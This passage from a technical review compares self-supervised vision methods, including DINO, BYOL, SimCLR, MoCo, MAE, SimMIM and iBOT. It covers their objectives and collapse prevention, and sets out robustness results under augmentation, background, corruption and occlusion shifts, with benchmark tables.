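Transformers were unstable under this training. With a batch of about 6,000 images, accuracy dipped sharply several times but recovered, and the final linear probe still reached 69.7%, compared with 72.6% for a batch of about 2,000. The sudden jumps in the gradients began in the first layer, which turns patches into vectors. Freezing that layer at its random starting weights made training smoother and, at the highest learning rate tested, raised accuracy by 1.7 points to 73.4%. A contrastive transformer can therefore lose one to three points without obviously failing, which is enough to distort a close comparison between objectives.

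### DINO

DINO is a self-distillation method that uses no negatives. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained a student network to predict the output of a teacher network with the same design. Both networks end in a softmax over K outputs, which work like classes that nobody has defined.

The program cuts two global crops from each image, typically covering more than half of it, and several smaller local crops. The teacher sees only the global crops, while the student sees all of them. For each global crop x and every other crop x′ of the same image, the loss is the cross-entropy between the two outputs:

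L = Σₓ Σₓ′≠ₓ H(Pₜ(x), Pₛ(x′)), where H(a, b) = −Σₖ aₖ log bₖ

Here Pₜ and Pₛ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. A student that sees only a cat's ear must therefore match the teacher's output for most of the cat. Local crops raised linear-probe accuracy from 72.5% to 76.1% in 300-epoch runs.

Gradient descent changes only the student. After each step, the teacher's weights θₜ move slightly towards the student's weights θₛ:

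θₜ ← λθₜ + (1 − λ)θₛ

λ rises from 0.996 to 1 during training. At 0.996, the teacher is roughly an average of the student's weights over the last 250 steps. The teacher was more accurate than the student throughout training, so the student had a better network to copy.

### Why DINO does not collapse

DINO could collapse by giving nearly all the probability to the same one of its K outputs for every image, or by spreading the probability evenly over all K. Either way, the student could match the teacher perfectly without using any information from the image.

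Centring prevents the first kind of collapse by subtracting a running average of the teacher's scores from its current scores before the softmax. If output 7 is high for every image, its average is high too, so the subtraction cancels its advantage and leaves only the differences between images.

Sharpening prevents the second kind of collapse, in which the output is spread evenly. The teacher's softmax uses a lower temperature than the student's, initially 0.04 compared with 0.1. Suppose both networks give two outputs scores of 0.2 and 0.1. The student's probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, but the teacher's are 0.92 and 0.08. To match the teacher, the student has to move its scores further apart, so an even spread is not a stable solution.

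Centring alone would cause the failure that sharpening prevents, and vice versa. Caron and colleagues confirmed this by removing them one at a time. Without centring, the entropy of the teacher's output fell to zero, meaning that all the probability was on one output. When they removed sharpening instead, the entropy rose to log K, its value when probability is spread evenly over all K outputs. In both cases the difference between teacher and student fell to zero.

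DINO also depends on a teacher that changes more slowly than the student. Accuracy was 0.1% (chance level for 1,000 classes) when the teacher was an exact copy of the current student, 66.6% when it was the student from the previous epoch, and 72.8% when it was a moving average of the student's weights. These figures come from a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by looking up the training images with the most similar features. The evidence that DINO avoids collapse is experimental, and there is no proof that it always will.

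BYOL, an earlier self-distillation method, prevents collapse differently. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) added a small predictor to the student and trained it to match the teacher's vector by squared error. Removing either the predictor or the slow teacher reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 0.3% or less.

### How augmentation determines what the network ignores

In all these methods, the network learns to match two randomly augmented views of an image. Information about how the views differ, such as the size of a hue shift, does not help with the match, so training favours features that leave it out. Information that the views share is useful if it also distinguishes the image from others. The choice of augmentations is therefore part of the objective, whereas in supervised training the labels still define the task if the augmentations change.

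Colour provides the clearest example. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colour histograms (counts of how often each pixel value occurs), while different photographs have different ones. With crops as the only augmentation, SimCLR can find most partners from the histogram and has little reason to learn about objects. Grill and colleagues measured the cost with linear probes on ImageNet:

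| Augmentations | BYOL | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 72.5% | 67.9% |
| No colour distortion | 63.4% | 45.7% |
| Crops only | 59.4% | 40.3% |

Using crops as the only augmentation lowered BYOL's accuracy by 13 points and SimCLR's by 28. Grill and colleagues suggest that BYOL's accuracy falls less because it doesn't use negative pairs. On their account, once SimCLR can distinguish images by colour, it gains little from learning other features, whereas BYOL's student still has to predict whatever else the teacher's output contains. This is plausible, but the two methods differ in other ways that could also explain the gap.

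As Chen, Kornblith and colleagues strengthened the colour distortion and then added blur, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.5%, while a supervised ResNet-50's fell from 77.0% to 75.4%. This makes it harder to compare objectives under one training recipe, because a recipe that suits SimCLR slightly lowers supervised accuracy, while one chosen for supervised training can severely reduce SimCLR's.

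### Which shifts this should help with

If the argument is right, the list of augmentations predicts where these methods should be robust.

| Change at test time | Do the two views differ in it? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, brightness, contrast | Yes | More robust |
| Blur | Yes | More robust |
| Framing, object size, hidden parts | Yes, through cropping | More robust |
| Drawing instead of photograph | No | No particular benefit |
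| New viewpoint | No | No particular benefit |
| New background | Often not | Possibly less robust |

Both views of a photograph are still photographs, so the loss does not train the network to represent a drawing of a cat like a photograph of one. It also does not train the network to match different viewpoints, because both crops come from the same camera position. A contrastive loss may even reduce robustness to these shifts. In a batch of 4,096 ImageNet images, about four others belong to the same class as any given image, and SimCLR treats them all as negatives, so it pushes apart two photographs of chairs taken from different sides just as it does a chair and a dog.

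Backgrounds are a greater concern. If both crops show the same meadow and few other images do, the model can use the meadow to match them. DINO's local crops could add to the problem, since the student may be given a crop that contains only grass and have to predict the teacher's output for a crop that shows a cow. Supervised networks also learn to associate grass with cows, but their training data includes at least some cows on beaches with the same label.

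### Measured invariances

*Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) tests the link between augmentation and invariance using three versions of MoCo-v2, a contrastive method, trained on ImageNet. One version used the usual augmentations, one used only crops and flips, and one used only colour distortion, greyscale and blur. The paper measures the cosine similarity between each network's features before and after the image is changed, where 1 means the features stayed the same.

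| Change | Supervised | Usual set | Crops and flips | Colour and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (digital) | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Rotation (digital) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Blur (digital) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Colour of the lighting (real textures) | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Viewpoint (real objects) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The three contrastive networks differ only in their augmentations, so differences in their results can be attributed to those augmentations. The colour results closely match the prediction and hold for both digital edits and real changes in lighting. However, training for invariance to colour made features more sensitive to position, and vice versa.

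Two results don't match the prediction. The usual augmentations, which include blur, made the network no more invariant to blur than the supervised one, but they did make it more invariant to viewpoint. Cropping seems to be responsible for the viewpoint result, since the network trained only on crops and flips did best. Crops shift and rescale an object and hide some of its parts, and turning the object has some of the same effects.

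However, stable features are not necessarily useful, since a collapsed network would score 1 on every row. On a set of real blurred photographs, an untrained network scored 0.91, slightly above both the supervised network (0.89) and the usual MoCo-v2 (0.90).

### Backgrounds

Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) tested the prediction about backgrounds directly in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*. They used ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad classes. Some versions of it paste the object onto the background of another image, and in the misleading version that background always comes from a different class. They tested MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV (which matches views by assigning them to the same cluster), then retrained each with an augmentation that separates objects from their backgrounds.

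| Model | Original images | Misleading background | Misleading background, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 95.6% | 77.2% | not applicable |
| MoCo-v2 | 92.7% | 67.0% | 82.2% |
| BYOL | 94.9% | 77.6% | 84.0% |
| SwAV | 94.1% | 69.0% | 74.4% |

MoCo-v2 and SwAV lost about 25 points to the misleading backgrounds, compared with 18 for the supervised network, as the prediction suggests. BYOL lost only 17, but its dependence on backgrounds grew with longer training, as measured by the gap between accuracy on images with backgrounds from the same class and accuracy on images with random ones. BYOL's gap grew from 6.6 points after 300 epochs to 9.1 after 1,000, while the supervised network's was 7.3. After their full training schedules, all three self-supervised methods had a larger gap than the supervised network.

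The retraining shows that the choice of views causes much of this weakness. BYOL and SwAV got their best results in the table when some of the views had the object pasted onto random backgrounds. MoCo-v2 was also given a negative that showed a different object on the same background as the view being matched, so relying on the background led to the wrong match. With the same loss function, MoCo-v2 went from ten points below the supervised network to five above it.

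The gains extended to other shifts. For fully trained BYOL, replacing some backgrounds with plain grey raised accuracy from 34.4% to 40.2% on ImageNet-R and from 20.8% to 23.9% on ObjectNet, but by only 0.8 points on clean ImageNet. A supervised ResNet-50 scored 36.1% on ImageNet-R. Renditions often have plain or unusual backgrounds, which may explain part of the gain on ImageNet-R. The same augmentations barely changed the clean accuracy of a supervised network (76.4% to 76.6% at best). On Places-205, a scene recognition task where the background is the subject, grey backgrounds lowered BYOL's accuracy from 44.5% to 40.0%.

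Ryali and colleagues' results also suggest that local crops reduce shape bias. SwAV, which uses local crops, had a shape bias of 17.0%, compared with 27.4% when trained without them and 22.1% for the supervised network. Like the random crops used in supervised training, local crops rarely contain a whole outline, so DINO's could have a similar effect, though this experiment did not include DINO.

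### Corruptions after pretraining

Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning More Robust than Supervised Learning?*, compared the two approaches on a wider range of changes. They used "contrastive" broadly, to include self-distillation and clustering. Some of their tests altered the images of the later task, and others altered the pretraining images. There were five kinds of change:

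- Gamma distortion raises each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power γ. A mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 0.87 at γ = 0.2 and 0.03 at γ = 5.
- Global shuffling cuts the image into squares and rearranges them.
- Local shuffling leaves the squares in place but scrambles the pixels inside each one.
- Synthetic data replaces the training photographs with generated images.
- Class imbalance leaves some classes with many images and others with very few.

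Zhong and colleagues measured robustness by the relative drop in accuracy, (clean − altered)/clean. In their first set of tests, they froze published ResNet-50 backbones pretrained on clean ImageNet and applied gamma distortion and shuffling to five smaller datasets. Two supervised backbones had average drops of 39.8% and 40.7%. Nine backbones from seven other methods (SimCLR-v2, MoCo-v2, BYOL, SimSiam, Barlow Twins, DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV) had average drops between 32.8% and 36.5%.

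One pattern relevant to the prediction is not visible in the averages. BYOL can be compared fairly with the supervised networks on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, because their clean accuracies are similar (67.4% for BYOL, 65.1% and 63.2% for the supervised networks). The table gives relative drops in per cent, with both supervised backbones in one column.

| Change | CIFAR-100, supervised | CIFAR-100, BYOL | Car models, supervised | Car models, BYOL |
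|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma 0.2 (brighter) | 19.6 / 15.7 | 13.8 | 13.2 / 7.0 | 0.8 |
| Gamma 5 (darker) | 32.3 / 28.1 | 26.0 | 32.5 / 23.8 | 17.0 |
| Pixels scrambled in 4-pixel squares | 52.8 / 55.7 | 52.3 | 40.4 / 45.2 | 17.2 |
| Pixels scrambled in 16 large squares | 64.1 / 70.0 | 63.6 | 84.9 / 91.6 | 89.6 |
| 16 large squares rearranged | 42.6 / 47.8 | 41.1 | 52.7 / 58.1 | 44.1 |
| 4-pixel squares rearranged | 60.5 / 66.1 | 61.3 | 83.6 / 93.7 | 88.9 |

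BYOL consistently does better than the supervised networks under gamma distortion, which resembles the brightness and contrast changes in its augmentations. Its largest advantage comes from scrambling the pixels within tiny squares of the car photographs. In photographs 256 pixels across, this mainly destroys fine detail, much as blur does. Results are mixed for changes that destroy the object's layout, which none of BYOL's augmentations do. When the image is cut into tiny pieces and rearranged, or pixels are scrambled within large squares, BYOL does about as well as the better supervised network or falls between the two. But when 16 large squares of the car photographs are rearranged, BYOL is still 9 to 14 points ahead, which the prediction does not explain.

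These tests are easier than ImageNet-C in one respect. Each change is fixed and applies to the whole dataset, so the nearest-neighbour classifier compares altered test images with training images altered in the same way. The results therefore show how much usable information the features still contain, not whether a classifier trained on clean images keeps working. Zhong and colleagues also fine-tuned whole networks on the altered datasets. Every method except Barlow Twins still outperformed supervised pretraining, and Barlow Twins did slightly worse than it.

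The results for transformers suggest that much of the advantage comes from the training recipe. The table gives average relative drops in per cent.

| Backbone | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, supervised | 27.1 | 32.3 | 49.0 |
| DeiT, supervised with heavy augmentation | 23.3 | 25.0 | 37.7 |
| MoCo v3 | 22.3 | 22.9 | 36.2 |
| DINO | 20.1 | 20.9 | 33.7 |

The two supervised transformers differ by 4 to 11 points, while DeiT is within about two points of MoCo v3. DINO leads DeiT by three to four points, but the models also differ in training length and use of local crops, so the lead can't be attributed to the loss alone. Under gamma distortion, DeiT nearly matches both MoCo v3 and DINO. At γ = 0.2 on CIFAR-10, the drop is 24.2% for the supervised ViT, 4.9% for DeiT, 4.4% for MoCo v3 and 4.0% for DINO. These results agree with Geirhos and colleagues' earlier finding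 that SimCLR's robustness to noise came largely from its augmentations.

Relative drops in accuracy can also be misleading. MAE, a masked image model, had the smallest drop on CIFAR-100 (29.0%), but its clean accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 83.9% for DINO, and it was less accurate than DINO under all the changes.

### Corruptions during pretraining

When Zhong and colleagues altered the pretraining images instead, the ranking reversed for gamma distortion and shuffling. On CIFAR-10, the average drop was 16.7% for supervised training and between 20.3% and 25.2% for MoCo-v2, BYOL, Barlow Twins and DINO. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, MoCo-v2 lost 28.0% on average, far more than the supervised network. The paper's text gives the supervised average as 6.65%, but the eight individual results average about 11%.

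In these tests the evaluation images had the same alteration as the pretraining images, so the tests measure learning from altered images more than robustness to a shift. Zhong and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on normal images, which does create a shift. The drops in the individual results average about 33% for the supervised network and 38% for MoCo-v2, a narrower gap.

Augmentation again seems to be the cause. When the squares of an image are shuffled before cropping, the two crops no longer show overlapping parts of a coherent scene, so matching them teaches the network little about objects. Zhong and colleagues cropped first and shuffled afterwards. With 16 squares, this raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 65.4% to 77.6%, close to its 82.6% on clean images. They did not change the contrastive loss, so most of the original drop came from augmentations that did not suit the images.

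Contrastive learning lost less accuracy than supervised learning when the training dataset as a whole changed. When generated images replaced the CIFAR-10 training images, supervised accuracy on real images fell from 87.8% to 80.0%, while MoCo-v2's fell from 82.6% to 82.2%. Pretraining on an imbalanced subset of ImageNet instead of a balanced one of equal size reduced the supervised network's accuracy by a relative 3.2% and MoCo-v2's by 0.7%. For classes with fewer than 20 images, the supervised network lost 8.6% and MoCo-v2 gained 1.2%. The supervised loss depends directly on how often each label occurs, whereas the contrastive loss uses no labels. The supervised network was still far more accurate after imbalanced pretraining (44.9% against 32.1%).

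One experiment does point to an effect of the loss itself. Zhong and colleagues measured how evenly the feature vectors f(x), scaled to length one, spread out over a sphere:

U = −log E[exp(−2‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²)]

The average E is over pairs of images x and x′, and a higher U means a more even spread. During supervised training the images of each class moved closer together, as in the supervision collapse that Doersch and colleagues described, while under MoCo-v2 they spread out. Zhong and colleagues then added a small reward for a higher U to the supervised loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy barely changed (94.18% to 94.21%), but accuracy rose from 72.9% to 74.5% at γ = 5 and from 39.7% to 44.3% with 16 squares rearranged. Penalising a higher U reduced both. Because the experiment changed the loss but kept the labels, it suggests that a loss that preserves differences within classes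 can add some robustness by itself, although the network was small and the images were tiny.

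## Masked image modelling

Masked image models learn by predicting hidden parts of an image from the rest, much as the language model BERT learns by filling in missing words. Like contrastive learning, the method needs no labels. Contrastive methods get their training signal mainly from crops and colour changes instead of hidden patches, so the two kinds of model should tolerate different changes at test time.

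### The masked autoencoder

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, introduced the best-known method, the masked autoencoder (MAE). For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a training step runs as follows:

1. The program cuts the image into 196 patches and picks 147 of them (75%) at random to hide.
2. The encoder, an ordinary vision transformer, processes only the other 49 patches, each with a code for its position.
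3. The program puts the 49 encoded patches back in their places and fills the gaps with copies of one learned vector, the mask token. It adds position codes again, since the mask tokens would otherwise be identical.
4. A small transformer, the decoder, processes all 196 vectors and predicts the pixels of each patch.
5. The loss compares the predictions with the original pixels, counting only the hidden patches.

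If M is the set of hidden patches, xᵢ holds the true pixel values of patch i and x̂ᵢ the predicted ones, the loss is the mean squared error

L = (1/|M|) Σᵢ∈M (1/P) ‖x̂ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

where P is the number of values in a patch (768 for 16 by 16 pixels in three colours).

After pretraining, the developer discards the decoder and keeps the encoder, which from then on receives all 196 patches.

Each epoch takes little compute because the encoder skips three quarters of each image. Pretraining a ViT-L this way for 1,600 epochs took 31 hours, while MoCo v3 took 36 hours for 300 epochs on the same hardware.

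### The experiments behind the design

He et al. changed one component at a time, using a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-1k for 800 epochs. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| Decoder with 1 layer instead of 8 | 84.8% | 65.5% |
| Mask tokens in the encoder as well | 84.2% | 59.6% |
| Target: normalised pixels | 85.4% | 73.9% |
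| Target: pixels without the finest detail | 84.6% | 72.3% |
| Target: discrete codes, as in BEiT | 85.3% | 71.6% |
| No augmentation | 84.0% | 65.7% |
| Crops plus colour distortion | 84.3% | 71.9% |
| Large blocks hidden, still 75% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

The masking ratio is high because neighbouring patches look alike. A network can fill a small gap by extending the lines and colours around it, without recognising anything. BERT typically hides only 15% of the words. For images, linear probe accuracy was highest when 75% of the patches were masked, and 19 points lower at the worst ratio tested. Fine-tuning was less sensitive to the ratio, and anything from 40% to 80% worked well.

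A deep decoder mainly helps probe accuracy. An autoencoder's last layers specialise in producing pixels, which helps little with recognition. With a separate decoder, most of that specialisation happens in layers that are discarded after pretraining. Decoder depth makes almost no difference after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can retrain the encoder's last layers.

Putting mask tokens in the encoder's input creates a small distribution shift, because they would make up three quarters of that input during pretraining but never appear in real use.

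Normalising the target means subtracting each patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, one four-pixel patch might have brightness values of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, and another 0.50, 0.52, 0.50 and 0.52. If the network predicts the correct mean for every pixel, its mean squared error is 0.09 on the first patch and 0.0001 on the second. After normalisation, both errors are 1. Faint texture therefore counts as much as strong contrast, and the network no longer has to predict how bright the patch is. Accuracy rose with this target and fell when the target left out the finest detail, so He and colleagues concluded that such high-frequency information is useful to the method.

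The discrete codes come from BEiT, an earlier masked image model that predicts a code for each patch instead of its pixels. Predicting codes worked about as well as predicting normalised pixels, but the network that assigns the codes was trained on 250 million images. A BEiT "pretrained on ImageNet-1k" has therefore benefited indirectly from a far larger dataset, which matters in comparisons meant to hold the training images fixed.

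MAE needs little augmentation because each pass hides different patches. Removing all augmentation lowered accuracy after fine-tuning by 0.9 points, and adding colour distortion, which SimCLR depends on heavily, made the results worse.

### What the task trains the network to tolerate

The obvious candidate is occlusion. Kong and Zhang (2022), in *Understanding Masked Image Modeling via Learning Occlusion Invariant Feature*, make the argument precise by rewriting MAE as a method that matches two views. Let f be the encoder and d the decoder. On the hidden patches, the loss is

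‖d(f(visible)) − hidden‖²

Suppose the encoder loses no information, so that some decoder d′ could recover the hidden patches from their own encoding. Then hidden ≈ d′(f(hidden)), and the loss becomes

‖d(f(visible)) − d′(f(hidden))‖²

Like contrastive learning, masked image modelling compares two views of one image, but its views are complementary sets of patches and it compares them in pixel space. To lower the loss, the encoder has to extract from either set the information it shares with the other.

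Kong and Zhang compared each network's features for full and partly hidden images. MAE's features stayed similar even with many patches missing, while those of MoCo v3 and a supervised network changed much more. Fine-tuning reduced the similarity, but it remained higher than in a network trained from scratch.

Masked image modelling gives the encoder no reason to ignore lighting, colour or texture, because the visible and hidden patches come from the same undistorted photograph and share these properties. A visible patch of brown fur is good evidence that the next patch is also brown fur, so an encoder that discarded colour and texture would predict hidden patches less accurately. The loss also weights every hidden patch equally, so a patch of lawn counts as much as a patch of the dog standing on it.

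| Change at test time | Does pretraining prepare the network for it? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or covered parts | Yes, in every image | More robust |
| Noise | No, and it corrupts detail that the loss rewards | Less robust |
| Blur | No, and it removes the same detail | Possibly less robust |
| Colour, brightness, contrast | No | No particular benefit |
| Sketches and other renditions | No, and the usual textures are missing | Possibly less robust |
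| Cluttered scenes | Partly | Better with covered objects, no better at ignoring other objects |

These predictions apply most directly to frozen features. He et al. fine-tune MAE with augmentations including RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, so the network can learn about colour changes and covered objects after pretraining. The fine-tuned model's scores on the ImageNet variants are therefore a less direct test of the predictions, and they also rise steeply with model size.

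### Changing only the mask

If masking determines what the network learns, changing the mask should change robustness even with the same images and loss. In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) offer a theory of how, modelling an image as a hierarchy in which high-level variables, such as an object's shape, generate lower-level ones, such as texture, which generate pixels. They prove that, for any mask, MAE's encoder recovers the smallest set of variables that accounts for everything the visible and hidden parts share.

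When only a few patches are hidden, the variables they share with the visible patches are mostly local textures. The theory predicts the same when nearly everything is hidden, because the few visible patches no longer cover enough of the image to determine its high-level variables. Moderate masking should therefore work best. This prediction is testable, although the proof assumes that the functions generating the image are invertible, which nobody can check for real photographs.

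Kong and colleagues pretrained a ViT-B with five masking ratios and tested linear probes. All figures are percentages.

| Patches hidden | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.5 | 34.7 | 9.4 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 |
| 25 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 11.5 | 18.7 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 60.1 | 46.7 | 13.9 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 24.6 |
| 75 | 67.4 | 54.2 | 18.2 | 25.2 | 15.5 | 25.6 |
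| 90 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 20.1 |

Shifted accuracy mostly follows clean accuracy, but the rows for 50% and 90% are exceptions. The 90% model is more accurate than the 50% model on ordinary photographs, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, yet it is 3.3 points worse on ImageNet-R and 2.1 points worse on ImageNet-Sketch, and it has a lower shape bias. So the mask seems to affect robustness to changes of style beyond its effect on clean accuracy, in the direction the theory predicts. The test sets are large enough to rule out sampling error, though another random seed might give a different gap.

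The size of the masked squares also matters. Kong and colleagues always masked 75% of the image, but used squares 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide. As the squares grew, accuracy rose from 10.7% to 18.8% to 28.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, and from 62.6% to 69.0% to 73.3% on ordinary ImageNet. Larger squares are harder to fill by continuing the texture at their edges, which could explain why accuracy rose more on sketches. However, this result needs some caution because the paper's text describes a drop in ImageNet accuracy at 32 pixels, which contradicts its table.

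### Attention, fine detail and texture

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) directly compared contrastive and masked image models. The main models were MoCo v3, which is contrastive, and SimMIM, which is a masked image model. Like MAE, SimMIM predicts pixels, but it feeds mask tokens to the encoder and has no deep decoder. Both models used a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-1k.

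They first measured attention distance, the average distance between a patch and the patches it draws information from, weighted by attention. In the later layers, this distance was much longer in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM. MoCo v3's attention often traced the outline of the whole object, but SimMIM's stayed close to each patch. DINO resembled MoCo v3, while MAE and BEiT resembled SimMIM.

MoCo v3's long range had a cost, because nearly every patch attended to the same places. Park and colleagues measured this with normalised mutual information. Let q be the patch doing the attending and k the patch it attends to:

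NMI = I(q, k) / √(H(q) H(k))

Here I is the mutual information between q and k, and H is entropy. The NMI is 0 if all patches attend to the same places, because q then gives no information about k, and 1 if every patch attends only to itself. In the later layers, MoCo v3 had a far lower NMI than SimMIM. MoCo v3's layers add almost the same vector to every patch in an image, which moves whole images apart but leaves the patches within an image hard to tell apart. SimMIM's layers add different vectors to different patches, which moves the patches within an image apart but leaves whole images hard to tell apart.

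Park and colleagues used Fourier analysis to separate coarse from fine variation in features across the image, and found much less fine variation in MoCo v3 than in a masked model. They concluded that contrastive models mainly use broad layout, while masked models mainly use edges and fine texture.

Two experiments with altered images supported this:

- On Stylized ImageNet, where shape and texture conflict, a linear probe of MoCo v3 relied on shape more than a supervised ViT did. SimMIM relied on texture more than the supervised ViT.
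- When the researchers added noise restricted to a narrow band of frequencies, high-frequency noise reduced SimMIM's accuracy much more than MoCo v3's.

Both results match the predictions for masked models. After fine-tuning the order was the same, but the gaps were much smaller.

The cause of these gaps is less certain. MoCo v3, unlike the masked models, trains on views with distorted colours. Hermann and colleagues raised a supervised network's shape bias through augmentation alone, so augmentation may also explain some of MoCo v3's shape bias. Because augmentation is part of a contrastive objective, the finding still applies to the methods as people use them, but it does not show that reconstruction by itself makes networks rely on texture.

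The evidence about attention range is stronger, because Park and colleagues also intervened on it. When they limited MoCo v3's attention to nearby patches, its linear probe got worse and its fine-tuned accuracy got better, so it behaved more like a masked model. They also trained a network on both losses at once:

L = (1 − λ) L_masked + λ L_contrastive

Combining the SimMIM and MoCo v3 losses with λ = 0.2 gave 68.8% accuracy on the species dataset iNaturalist 2018, compared with 62.1% for SimMIM and 66.2% for MoCo v3 alone. The combination also beat both on ImageNet, under fine-tuning and under a linear probe. Its early layers behaved like SimMIM's and its later layers like MoCo v3's, which suggests that the model learns partly different things from the two losses.

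### Blur and occlusion after fine-tuning

*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, by Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026), tests two of the predictions on a ViT-B pretrained with MAE and then fine-tuned. The main tests used ten ImageNet classes with 50 images each.

The first test applied Gaussian blur at ten levels, which differ in window width and in how evenly the window averages its pixels. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the network's features for the clean and blurred images.

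| Width of window | Accuracy | Similarity to clean features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels (four levels) | 89.8% to 87.4% | 0.97 to 0.91 |
| 7 pixels (four levels) | 82.6% to 81.2% | 0.88 to 0.85 |
| 11 pixels (two levels) | 80.8% | 0.79 |

Accuracy fell by nine points from the mildest blur to the strongest. One might expect a network that depends on fine detail to lose more, although even the widest blur window covers less than one patch. With only 500 images, each accuracy also has a margin of error of about three points either way. The small spread that Shrivastava and colleagues report between runs does not include this uncertainty.

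In the second test, Shrivastava and colleagues ranked the patches by their estimated contribution to the prediction and removed the top ones first. They estimated the contributions with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights through all the layers. Accuracy remained high with 50% of the patches removed, dropped sharply beyond 60%, and was still 60.8% with 90% removed. The similarity to the clean features was 0.85 at 50% removal and 0.67 at 90%.

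The occlusion result fits the prediction, but it does not show that masked pretraining caused the robustness, because the study did not run the same tests on supervised, contrastive or self-distillation networks. Masked pretraining may not be the cause, since the supervised transformer in Naseer and colleagues' tests also handled missing patches well, and CutMix during fine-tuning may help further. A convincing test would fine-tune several backbones with the same recipe and remove the same patches from each image for all of them, because ranking patches by each network's own attention can remove different patches for different networks.

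Shrivastava and colleagues also tested the network on ImageNet-C. Accuracy stayed above 75% for many corruptions, including the weather effects, two kinds of blur and JPEG compression, but fell more steeply with noise, which agrees with Park and colleagues' results. Blur only removes some fine detail, whereas noise adds misleading detail, and a fine-tuned network may be less affected by a missing cue than by a false one. The network also performed poorly on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A.

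The two studies disagree about attention range. Shrivastava and colleagues report that MAE's attention distance is about 80 to 120 pixels in every layer, and conclude that it attends to the whole image from the start. A patch that attended equally to every part of a 224-pixel image would average about 117 pixels, so these values are hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' finding that contrastive models attend over longer distances. Park and colleagues' ranking is probably more reliable, because they measured all the models in the same way, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues took their comparison with a standard ViT from an earlier paper's plot.

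### Combining masked prediction with self-distillation

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, joined masked prediction to DINO's self-distillation. The student receives views with some patches replaced by mask tokens, while the teacher receives the same views complete. One loss is DINO's, which matches the class tokens of different views. The other asks the student to predict the teacher's output for each hidden patch:

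L = L_DINO − Σᵢ∈M Σₖ Pₜ,ᵢ(k) log Pₛ,ᵢ(k)

Pₜ,ᵢ and Pₛ,ᵢ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for patch i, and k runs over the outputs. The student is therefore not trained to reproduce pixels. DINOv2, which Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained on a much larger image dataset, keeps both losses but uses a separate projection head for each. It also changes how the teacher's outputs are balanced across the batch and adds a term that spreads the features out.

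The masked loss works poorly without the DINO loss. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with a small transformer, linear-probe accuracy was 74.2% with both losses, 72.5% with the DINO loss alone and 29.8% with the masked loss alone. Without the DINO loss, the teacher's outputs for the patches apparently carry little meaning, so the student learns little from predicting them.

Adding the masked loss to DINO should help with occlusion in particular, but the evidence for this is weak. Zhou and colleagues compared linear probes of iBOT and DINO, using the same images and backbone. iBOT scored 1.2 and 1.4 points higher than DINO in two occlusion tests, hardly more than its 0.9-point lead on clean images. On ImageNet-C, iBOT's mean corruption error was 48.1 and DINO's was 51.7, a 7% reduction, while the clean error fell by 4%. Predicting a teacher's output does not reward keeping fine detail the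 way predicting pixels does. This may be why iBOT shows no sign of the weakness to corruptions predicted for MAE.

These hybrids make it hard to treat masked models as a separate family. Masking is a way to alter a method's input, while contrastive learning and self-distillation are ways to compare its outputs, so a method can combine masking with either.

| Method | How the input changes | What the loss compares |
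|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, MoCo v3 | Crops, colour distortion | Outputs for the same and different images |
| DINO | Crops, colour distortion | Student's and teacher's outputs |
| MAE, SimMIM | Hidden patches | Predicted and true pixels |
| BEiT | Hidden patches | Predicted and true codes |
| iBOT, DINOv2 | All of these | Student's and teacher's outputs, for images and patches |

To test how much the last column matters, Kong and Zhang kept MAE's masks but replaced reconstruction with the contrastive InfoNCE loss. They had to add colour distortion, apparently because the network could otherwise match the two sets of patches by colour alone. After 400 epochs of pretraining and then fine-tuning, this version reached 83.1% on ImageNet, compared with 83.2% for MAE. On clean photographs, hiding patches seems to matter more than reconstructing them. The two versions may still differ in robustness,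 because the contrastive one no longer has to preserve texture and has learned to ignore some changes in colour.

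## Corruptions and renditions with the pretraining images held fixed

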